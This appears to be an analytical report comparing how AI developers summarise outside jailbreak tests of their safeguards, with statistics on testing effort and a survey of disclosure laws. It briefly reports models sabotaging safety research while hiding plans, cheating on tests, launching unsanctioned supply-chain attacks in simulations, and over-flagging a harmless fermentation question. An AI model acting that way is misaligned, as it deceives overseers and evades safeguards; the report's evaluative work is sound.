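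UK AISI saw little sign that models become more robust to attack as they become more capable. In data from a public attack contest it ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to exploit if it understands a disguised request that a weaker monitor doesn't.

### Five hours for one harm and ten minutes for another

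Robustness also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk dated 1 December 2025, Xander Davies described an unnamed model that his team at UK AISI had attacked. Jailbreaking it took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

The difference comes from where companies have put their effort. A classifier trained to recognise help with biological weapons may add hours to an attack on that subject without slowing attacks on others. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block, because a strict rule inconveniences fewer people.

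A system card can therefore be accurate about one kind of misuse and misleading about the model as a whole. Suppose the developer of Davies's model wrote that government experts had needed five hours to defeat its biological safeguards. That would be true, but many readers would take it as a measure of how well the whole model was protected. Someone seeking help with a harm the classifier didn't cover would face only the defence that took ten minutes to defeat. Davies gave this as a reason why a model can look very robust in its system card and yet, soon after release, people post its harmful output on social media.

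Readers of the cards discussed so far can easily make this mistake because the outside tests are often narrow. UK AISI's seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent concerned biology, while the outside attacks in the Fable 5 card concerned hacking. A developer could prevent much of the confusion by listing the categories that its extra safeguards don't cover and reporting how long a jailbreak takes in those categories.

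Developers can reasonably defend most heavily against the gravest harms, but Davies did not say what the ten-minute categories were. The gap could matter little if they consisted of insults and crude jokes, or a great deal if they included help with explosives. The Trends Report adds that coverage can be patchy even within a protected category, where models answer some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer that tested only the well-covered requests would also get a result that overstated the category's protection.

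### FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI compared products from four companies. The testers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A computer combined these at random into 1,000 complete attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. FAR.AI sent the attacks through the companies' ordinary APIs, so it tested whatever safeguards the companies applied to API customers.

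FAR.AI tested whether the attacks could extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose openly, and the rest asked for technical details with little legitimate use. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three stages.

1. Each attack faced eight requests per field and advanced in any field where it succeeded on at least four.
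2. It then faced 24 new requests in that field and again needed to succeed on half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54.

The first stage alone required 240,000 prompts for four models. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the week of 29 June. It tested the newer Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July. These are the results for each company's latest model.

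| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

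Testers, like developers, can oversimplify results when they summarize them, and FAR.AI's publicity goes further than its data in one place. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field. The expert-guided attacks, which generally worked better, included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

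The zeros for Claude and GPT also don't rule out working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so about 300,000 of them could be working jailbreaks. An attacker choosing at random would still need a long search to find one, and the $14,000 estimate reflects that search.

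FAR.AI's automated graders were also strict. On a sample of 600 responses, they missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers considered jailbroken and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. If those error rates applied equally to every attack, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The true number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher than FAR.AI reported.

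This could also distort comparisons between fields. The graders missed about a third of successful answers in biology, so at that rate even a perfect biological jailbreak would score only about 67% and fail the test. The error rate must vary between attacks, because FAR.AI counted ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But grading errors may partly explain why Grok and Gemini appeared much stronger in biology than in most other fields. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said the main reason was that companies began their safeguard work with biology, which fits Davies's account.

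FAR.AI found no difference in grading errors large enough to explain why two models had hundreds of jailbreaks and the other two had none, so these errors don't undermine the ranking. FAR.AI's earlier reports to OpenAI and Anthropic about weaknesses in their safeguards are more likely to have distorted it, because they may have made the companies' later products better at resisting FAR.AI's style of attack. But most of the techniques were public, so any company could have prepared for them.

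### Why GPT-5.6 held against FAR.AI but not UK AISI

FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol within days of its general release, and none of the attacks succeeded. UK AISI, however, had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its tests. The results are compatible because the two teams tested different things.

| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| System | The public API, after release | Versions supplied by OpenAI before the general release |
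| Access | What an ordinary API customer sees | The monitor's reasoning, OpenAI's policy text and live classifier labels |
| Effort | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance | Experts developing new attacks, often within hours |
| Task | Written answers in five fields | Hacking requests, including long tasks with tools |
| Success | At least 75% of the requests in one field | A jailbreak that worked across malicious cyber requests |

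The freedom to adapt attacks probably mattered most. FAR.AI used some scripted follow-up messages but never changed an attack in response to a refusal. UK AISI's experts could see how a classifier reacted and then try something else. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

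OpenAI worked to mitigate UK AISI's jailbreaks before launch, but those repairs do not seem to explain the result either. GPT-5.5 also held against all 1,500 attacks, even though UK AISI had needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it. A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable to a skilled team.

Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. UK AISI needed only hours, probably in part because it had privileged access. FAR.AI's test is a reasonable guide to what happens when someone assembles attacks from the internet, and UK AISI's is a better guide to what a well-resourced team with inside information could achieve, so neither figure alone describes the danger. In February 2026, UK AISI also published research showing that an automated attack can produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended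 systems.

The two testers reach different conclusions about the future. Davies expects attackers to keep answering better defences with more sophisticated attacks, and thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem. Gleave doubted for a decade that anyone could make AI models robust, but now believes that defenders can have the advantage when the harm requires detailed help over many exchanges, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

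UK AISI's success with long hacking tasks counts against applying Gleave's argument to GPT-5.6's pre-launch safeguards, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about what the right combination of defences could achieve. Gleave is also more pessimistic about dual-use work, and hacking is often dual-use. In such work, a monitor may see the whole conversation and still be unable to tell an attacker from a defender.

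Both are more worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the refusals and run the model without monitors, and the developer cannot patch copies that people already have. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. The first version of the leaderboard excludes these models while FAR.AI works out a fair standard for them.

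### What the companies did with the findings

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The published results predate any fixes the companies made in response.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that people should not read the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Shah said the company tests extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, did not respond to a request for comment.

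Shah has a point about severity. FAR.AI measured whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were accurate or would help someone cause harm. Its outside reviewers also disagreed about some of the chemical and explosives requests, which can have legitimate uses. Research on whether jailbreaking makes a model less accurate is mixed. One group found accuracy losses of up to 92% in a model trained to refuse mathematics questions, while recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer frontier models.

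But the objection doesn't explain why the same requests and attacks produced 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for two competitors. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, so failing it is more informative than passing it. Google would have answered the finding more directly by showing that the jailbroken answers were harmless, or by inviting FAR.AI to test a repaired version.

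Grok's safeguards improved unevenly between versions 4.3 and 4.5. The newer model eliminated the ten biological jailbreaks that testers had found with expert guidance, but in the other four fields it had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

Companies also disagree about what deserves a fix. Gleave, without naming the companies, says FAR.AI reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer and heard that fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another treated a similar report as a top priority. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

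FAR.AI has published one follow-up that shows why testers should retest models after a fix. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it said its work, including a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful views, had prompted OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) then examined newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, but Gemini had become worse. Although this is a different harm from weapons or hacking, the organisation that found the problem tested again and published an unfavourable result. Most of the developers' accounts of their fixes include no such result.

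### A covert government test and newer scoreboards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned each service one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. Each service produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) dates the tests to May.

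The developers had no chance to prepare for these tests or influence how they were reported. However, GAO's public summary labels the services Platform A to Platform D, so readers know which four services GAO tested but not which result belongs to each. Even if the results were matched to names, they would not support a ranking, because GAO tested each service in only one scenario.

GAO's finding is compatible with FAR.AI's results of zero for Claude and GPT. GAO needed only one feasible plan, while FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on 54 of 72 requests. FAR.AI's test also had no category for physical attacks on the grid. Someone planning a single attack may not need a universal jailbreak, so a test for universal jailbreaks alone can miss a real danger.

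Other groups now publish results for newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which has also tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. Google's model was about four times as likely to fail on a chemical request, though neither figure shows how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak. Gemini 4 Neon showed no sign of the special strength in biology that FAR.AI had seen in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

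Another weakness of a ranking that counts only successful attacks is that a model that refused everything would come first. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that credits models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, including when common jailbreak techniques are used.

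## The accounts compared: what is relayed and what is missing

The table below shows what information the public accounts of 13 outside safeguard tests include, from who carried out each test to whether the tester has published its own account.

In the table, "stated" means that the account gives a definite answer, and "partly" means that the answer lacks something the reader needs, such as the hours of work or the exact version. The marks show how informative the account is, not how well the product did, so OpenAI gets a "stated" for admitting that it was still patching a GPT-5 jailbreak at launch. In the last column, "stated" means that the tester published its findings, and "partly" means that it published a statement without findings or that the developer quoted the tester.

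| Product and tester | Tester named | Version | Access | Effort | Finding | Fix claimed | Retest by finder | Tester's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI | Stated | Partly | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI | Stated | Stated | Partly | Absent | Stated | Stated | Absent | Partly |
| ChatGPT Agent, FAR.AI | Stated | Partly | Absent | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
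| GPT-5, UK AISI | Stated | Partly | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly |
| GPT-5, FAR.AI | Stated | Partly | Partly | Stated | Stated | Partly | Absent | Stated |
| Claude classifiers in 2025, CAISI and UK AISI | Stated | Partly | Stated | Absent | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly |
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI | Stated | Partly | Absent | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated |
| GPT-5.5, private teams | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |
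| Claude Fable 5, UK AISI | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Claude Fable 5 after the Amazon report, CAISI | Stated | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| GPT-5.6, UK AISI | Stated | Partly | Stated | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| GPT-5.6, four private teams | Absent | Partly | Stated | Partly | Absent | Stated | Absent | Absent |
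| GPT-6 Astra, four private teams | Absent | Partly | Stated | Absent | Stated | None needed | None needed | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable, particularly between "stated" and "partly", but the main pattern doesn't depend on them. Developers clearly described the finding in ten of the 13 cases. In only one case, GPT-5.5, they clearly stated whether the finder had retested the fix, reporting that UK AISI had been unable to check it. In five other cases, the developer mentioned further testing by the same people but didn't report whether the old attacks now failed.

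Testing effort is the next most poorly reported of the facts that a developer could supply alone. Only four accounts give a usable figure, and two of those are for FAR.AI. The three accounts that don't name the testers all cover OpenAI's private campaigns from 2026.

### Three tests of a faithful summary

A developer's summary of an outside test is faithful if it passes three tests:

1. Is anything stated wrongly?
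2. Is anything important left out?
3. Does the summary give the same impression as the finding?

A developer can report a true finding but omit the circumstances that limit it, or include every relevant fact but put the worst ones where few people will read them.

Developers do well on accuracy. No tester's own account in these cases flatly contradicts the developer's description of a safeguard finding. UK AISI's account of GPT-5.5, as Digital Watch relays it, agrees with OpenAI's on the universal jailbreak, the source of the queries and the unverified fix. FAR.AI's and OpenAI's descriptions of the GPT-5 bypass come closest to conflicting, but both could be true.

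This is a weak pass, however, because testers published their own findings in only two of the 13 cases, and readers would have little chance of noticing an error in the other 11. The testers would probably notice one. UK AISI and CAISI referred readers to the companies' posts, which is some reassurance, but only about the 2025 work.

### What the developers left out

An omission matters if the missing fact would change how much weight a reader gives to the rest of the account. By this standard, developers can reasonably leave out the wording of a jailbreak, but not how many hours testers spent on a failed search or who checked a fix.

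In the ChatGPT Agent card, OpenAI wrote that it gave both UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, early access to attack the biological safeguards. It then described UK AISI's work but reported nothing that it clearly attributed to CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, run no tests, or contributed to the seven universal attacks, which OpenAI credits to "they" in a passage mostly about UK AISI. A reader who sees CAISI's name could easily count it as a second government check on the same safeguards.

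The GPT-5.6 card shows that OpenAI can relay UK AISI's results in detail. The institute also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research. When placed in situations where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, it planned the sabotage in its reasoning without telling the user. The model also attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in the institute's hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

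OpenAI passes on UK AISI's caution that comparisons with older models are uncertain where they rely on the models' reasoning, because the institute could read the full reasoning only for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI gives no figures in its account of the institute's safeguard tests in the same card.

Omissions can also make the developer look worse. OpenAI didn't say what UK AISI's testers could see during their six hours of work on GPT-5.5, which may have made its product look weaker than it was. At least some of the gaps probably come from brevity or inconsistent habits rather than a plan to hide bad news.

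### Where the summary and the finding give different impressions

Developers fail the third test most clearly. Four of their shorter accounts are more reassuring than the detailed ones they are based on.

In the opening summary of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI writes that its "safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release". This may well be true, but it describes how much testing was done and leaves out the worst result, which is that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI discloses those jailbreaks much later in the card, so the card as a whole passes the second test on this point, but its summary fails the third.

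Anthropic's summary of Fable 5's cyber safeguards is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's partial success against them within hours. Its summary of the newer Constitutional Classifiers omits the qualifications that Cunningham and colleagues attach to their result.

OpenAI's post and card on GPT-6 Astra, published two days apart, differ in the same way. The post, *Path to Astra* (2026), compares Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks with GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but omits the card's caution that the attackers had aimed the prompts at earlier models.

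In the post, OpenAI also described its retesting of old attacks as a way to make sure that "all jailbreaks found from our previous testing periods remain covered". In the card, it reported "no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks evaluated". The card's claim is narrower because OpenAI may not have evaluated every old jailbreak and doesn't define a "material" regression.

News reports can widen the gap between a test and public accounts of it. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, the jailbreak worked on "every malicious cyber query tested" and a configuration issue prevented verification of OpenAI's "patch". The article omitted that OpenAI supplied the queries, and it described the company's "several updates to the safeguard stack" as a fix for this particular flaw.

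UK AISI's Trends Report found universal jailbreaks, but UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) described them with the government's softer phrase, "some form of bypass".

### Passages that count in the developers' favour

Developers also published findings that they could easily have left out. OpenAI disclosed that it was still patching a complete bypass when GPT-5 came out and that UK AISI couldn't verify the GPT-5.5 fix. In the GPT-5.6 card, it reported that the institute expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had already found. It also published FAR.AI's warning that the monitoring of ChatGPT Agent could be a single point of failure. Anthropic printed UK AISI's interim statement on Fable 5 verbatim, including the parts that fit poorly with Anthropic's own summary. Without these disclosures, outsiders would know far less about how often the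 safeguards failed.

The best example of relaying an outside result is OpenAI's account of a capability test by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR tested how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete without help, but the model cheated so often that METR did not consider the measurement robust. OpenAI linked to METR's full report and labelled the paragraph that followed as OpenAI's own summary. The summary included the unfavourable result, and OpenAI introduced its own explanation for the cheating with "We believe". Readers can therefore tell METR's views from OpenAI's and check the summary against the full report.

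OpenAI's entry on UK AISI's safeguard tests in the same card has no such label or link. AISI may not have published anything to link to. As of late October 2026, the index of posts on its website includes an evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking ability but no title about the safeguards of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

The institute does publish unwelcome findings about named products. On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, it reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. So a general reluctance to embarrass developers can't explain its silence about safeguards.

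### What research on reporting adds

Research on AI evaluation has found similar gaps on a much larger scale, although mostly in tests of capability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) analyses 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. Of nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. For 180 pairings, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. For these, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic details needed to reproduce the result, and the developers supplied none.

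In safeguard testing the roles are partly reversed, with the developer usually giving the fullest account available and the outside tester often publishing no findings. One likely reason is that a tester who gets special access to unreleased safeguards depends on the developer's cooperation, whereas anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark and publish the score. Even where outsiders reported more than developers did, the 16.6% figure shows that they left out most of what a reader would need.

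*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what companies promise to do. It gives Anthropic's policy 90% for sharing evaluation results with the public, governments and others, but 50% for having third parties replicate its evaluations of whether its protections are strong enough. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing key materials and seeking expert input, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to replicate the results. This fits the 2025 classifier case, in which Anthropic described five kinds of weakness and its response to each, but didn't report any retest result from the institutes that found them.

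Even if developers disclosed more, they would still control what readers see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that if outside evaluators of AI companies published only short summaries, readers would not have enough detail to assess the evidence behind the conclusions. It recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. Developers would have a limited time to point out factual errors and narrowly defined rights to redact.

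By that standard, almost all the accounts in the table are summaries, and they are weaker still because the developer wrote them. Quarterly reports would be excessive for a one-off test of safeguards, but the same division of control would work. The tester would write the findings, and the developer could correct mistakes and remove details that would help an attacker.

*Embedded Assessments* also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing its findings. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would allow them to suppress the worst results. This possibility also limits any comparison of published cases, because a test whose findings were completely blocked would be missing from the table altogether, rather than listed with several cells marked "absent". Nothing in these 13 cases suggests that this has happened, but they could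 not show it if it had.

Researchers have also proposed common formats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites "Audit cards", a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues for putting AI evaluations in context, and STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports. A common format would be most useful for reporting access and effort, which developers now report for some tests and not for others. Omissions would also be easier to notice, because they would appear as blank fields.

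### What hours of unsuccessful search can prove

Effort is especially important when testers find nothing. Suppose that a team finds jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and that each discovery is independent of the others. The chance that it finds none in *T* hours is then

chance of finding none = e^(−*rT*)

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper bound on the rate of *r* = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*. If the true rate were higher, a search of that length would have found at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time.

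FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent without finding a complete bypass. This puts the upper bound on the rate of bypasses at 3/40 per hour, or one per 13 hours of work, so the search was too short to rule out that a similar team would need less than two working days on average. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version of Anthropic's new classifiers without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. This is much stronger evidence, with an upper bound of one per 567 hours.

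The bound also depends on what counts as a success. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in those classifiers, and it worked on at least six of the eight questions. If this counts as one success instead of none, the upper bound for the same search is about 4.7/*T*, or roughly one per 360 hours.

Even the lower rate could be a problem for a popular product. At one universal jailbreak per 567 hours, a thousand people searching for ten hours each would be expected to find about 18 in total, unless the developer banned them first.

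OpenAI reports that the four private teams that attacked GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met its criteria, but it doesn't say how long they searched, so the same calculation isn't possible for them. The upper bound would be one such jailbreak per ten hours if they searched for 30 hours, and one per thousand hours if they searched for 3,000.

### Why the rate is not constant

These figures are unreliable because the chance that an hour of testing produces a jailbreak depends on the testers as well as on the safeguards.

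Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found several with automated tools and a lot of work. A bound calculated from the participants' hours would have been badly misleading about those experts.

Finding a vulnerability can also take many hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, and the only universal jailbreak of an intermediate design took 100. Suppose that nobody can break a certain system without at least 30 hours of continuous work. Then 170 people who search for ten hours each have no chance of success, while 17 people who search for 100 hours each might succeed. The formula gives both groups the same bound because each spends 1,700 hours. The 1,736 hours for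 the final classifiers is an estimated total for all the red-teamers, so readers can't tell from it how many of them searched for long enough.

Testers' access also affects the rate at which they find attacks, and is probably one reason UK AISI found universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent while FAR.AI found no complete bypass. A bound from one team's search therefore doesn't apply to a team with different access.

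Criteria are harder to compare because each developer sets its own. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks on the old classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, while guessing would give about 25%. Both attacks would count as successful if any prohibited answer were enough, but neither might if the model had to keep most of its ability, as OpenAI required for Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, so as of September 2026 companies had not agreed on one.

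The rate can also change during a test. Testers improve as they learn how a system behaves, and developers patch weaknesses as testers report them. Time spent testing the first version is therefore poor evidence about the last one. The 3/*T* rule is still useful for checking safety claims, because it gives the strongest conclusion that a search that finds nothing could support under ideal conditions. A 40-hour search can't establish that a jailbreak takes hundreds of hours to find, however good the testers are.

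### What overlap between teams could reveal

The number of jailbreaks testers find doesn't show how many remain. If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings can help estimate that number. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Here is an invented example. Team A finds 10 jailbreaks, team B finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. Team B therefore found 40% of the jailbreaks that team A had shown to exist. If team B also found 40% of all the jailbreaks there are, its 8 discoveries imply a total of 20:

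estimated total = (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

Together the teams found 14 different jailbreaks (10 + 8 − 4), so about 6 remain unseen.

The overlap matters more than the number of reports. The developer would receive 18 reports from the same two teams whether they had one jailbreak in common or eight. With one in common, the estimated total would be 80, with 63 unseen. If all 8 of team B's jailbreaks were also on team A's list, the estimate would be 10, with none unseen.

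The estimate is rough with numbers this small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 19 in the original example, with a standard error of 4. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The set of jailbreaks stays the same while both teams search.
- The teams work independently.
- Every jailbreak is equally easy to find.
- Someone can tell reliably whether two reports describe the same jailbreak.

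Real safeguard tests violate all of these assumptions to some degree. OpenAI kept changing the GPT-5.6 safeguards while the private teams were attacking them, so a jailbreak that worked in the first week might have stopped working by the fourth. The contractors who tested GPT-5 shared their discoveries in a chat channel. Some jailbreaks are also much easier to find, and both teams will tend to find those. Sharing and easy jailbreaks increase the overlap between the teams' findings, which makes the estimated total too low. If a developer assigns the teams different subjects, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

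The last assumption is difficult because it is unclear what counts as a single jailbreak. Two prompts may use the same trick in different words, or different tricks may exploit the same fault in a classifier. A developer could count by underlying fault, which would also be the most useful way to organise repairs.

None of the system cards discussed here reports how much the teams' findings overlapped. The GPT-5.6 tests were a good opportunity to do so, since UK AISI, four private organisations and OpenAI's own automated search all looked for universal jailbreaks in the same family of models. OpenAI tried to reproduce UK AISI's jailbreaks and worked on the private teams' findings, so it could have compared them. It could have published how many jailbreaks each team found, and how many were found by more than one team, without describing any attack. If the teams mostly found the same jailbreaks,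 then by mitigating all the private teams' findings, as it says it did, OpenAI would have dealt with a large share of the weaknesses that such teams can find. If they mostly found different ones, many more would probably remain.

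## Why details are withheld, and what the law requires developers to report

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of a longer internal report. It says the internal report contains details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information useful to attackers. Since that is only one example, OpenAI may have left out other details because they were commercially sensitive or unflattering, or because nobody thought readers would want them. Readers can't tell which reason explains a particular gap.

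### Which details would help an attacker

The wording of a jailbreak has to stay secret while the jailbreak works, and probably for some time after the developer blocks it. UK AISI's attacks on o3 also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, so an attack that fails against one product may still work against another. A skilled reader can sometimes reconstruct a jailbreak from just a description of the method.

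Internal policies are sensitive for a similar reason. Someone who knows exactly what help a developer permits can word a request to fall just within the limits. Publishing the test questions would show attackers what the developer most wants to block. The questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test.

In biology, a description of the threat can itself be dangerous. While preparing for models more capable than GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote four scenarios involving novel biological threats and based six test tasks on them. It showed the scenarios to selected outsiders but kept them out of the card. It did publish that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used in attempting the tasks.

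Developers can much more safely publish how many hours testers worked, which version they attacked and how a retest turned out, because none of these details helps anyone write a jailbreak. They have already done so in some cases, for example by reporting FAR.AI's 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI's failure to verify the GPT-5.5 fix.

There are two reasonable objections to always publishing how long testers took to break the safeguards and the results of retests. A short time might encourage criminals to try, and they would learn from a failed retest that a known weakness is still open. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily make the first objection, since both have published times of a few hours. The second is stronger, but it only justifies waiting until the fix works before publishing the result. OpenAI didn't wait with GPT-5, and disclosed on release day that it was still patching a complete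 bypass.

### Who controls a tester's wording

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to require its approval for what outside assessors publish, since a tester who has read the monitor's reasoning and the policy text could easily reveal too much. But a general right of approval also lets a developer object to a conclusion it dislikes.

This right may not extend to the government institutes, but developers give them access voluntarily, so they have to weigh the benefit of publishing a critical report against the risk of losing future tests. Suppose an institute expects to run ten more tests with a developer, and considers publishing the report half as valuable as running one test. Publishing then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of losing all ten tests by more than 5 percentage points. So even a small risk could deter an institute from publishing, without any threat from the developer.

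The public record is somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI continued to give UK AISI access after two unwelcome findings. UK AISI confirmed its GPT-5.5 jailbreak in its own words in April 2026, and OpenAI still gave it extensive access to the GPT-5.6 safeguards. OpenAI then reported that the institute had broken GPT-5.6 in every round, and the institute still had early access to GPT-6 Astra. These cases don't rule out self-censorship, because a finding that an institute decided not to publish would leave no public trace.

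UK AISI also has reasons to keep some information from the developers themselves. If a developer learned the institute's full methods, it could train a model to pass the tests without making the model much safer.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California, New York and the European Union have all made rules that cover outside tests.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
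|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement | The same | A high-level summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What only regulators get | Reports of critical incidents, and summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models | The same | The full report, including test results, sample outputs and the access given to outside evaluators |
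| Maximum fine for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading information given to the Commission |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

#### California

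The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the summaries listed in the table, which it can do in a system card.

SB 53's duty to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" is vague. A developer could arguably meet it by naming the testers and saying in a sentence what they examined. The law doesn't specifically require developers to report the hours of testing, the version tested, the testers' access or the outcome of a retest. OpenAI's short entry on UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 probably goes further than the law requires.

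The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the range of misuse that testers study. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon can count. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or escapes the control of its developer or user. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write exploits but directs the attack personally, the attack may therefore fall outside the definition. Much of what UK AISI found in 2026 was jailbreaks of this kind.

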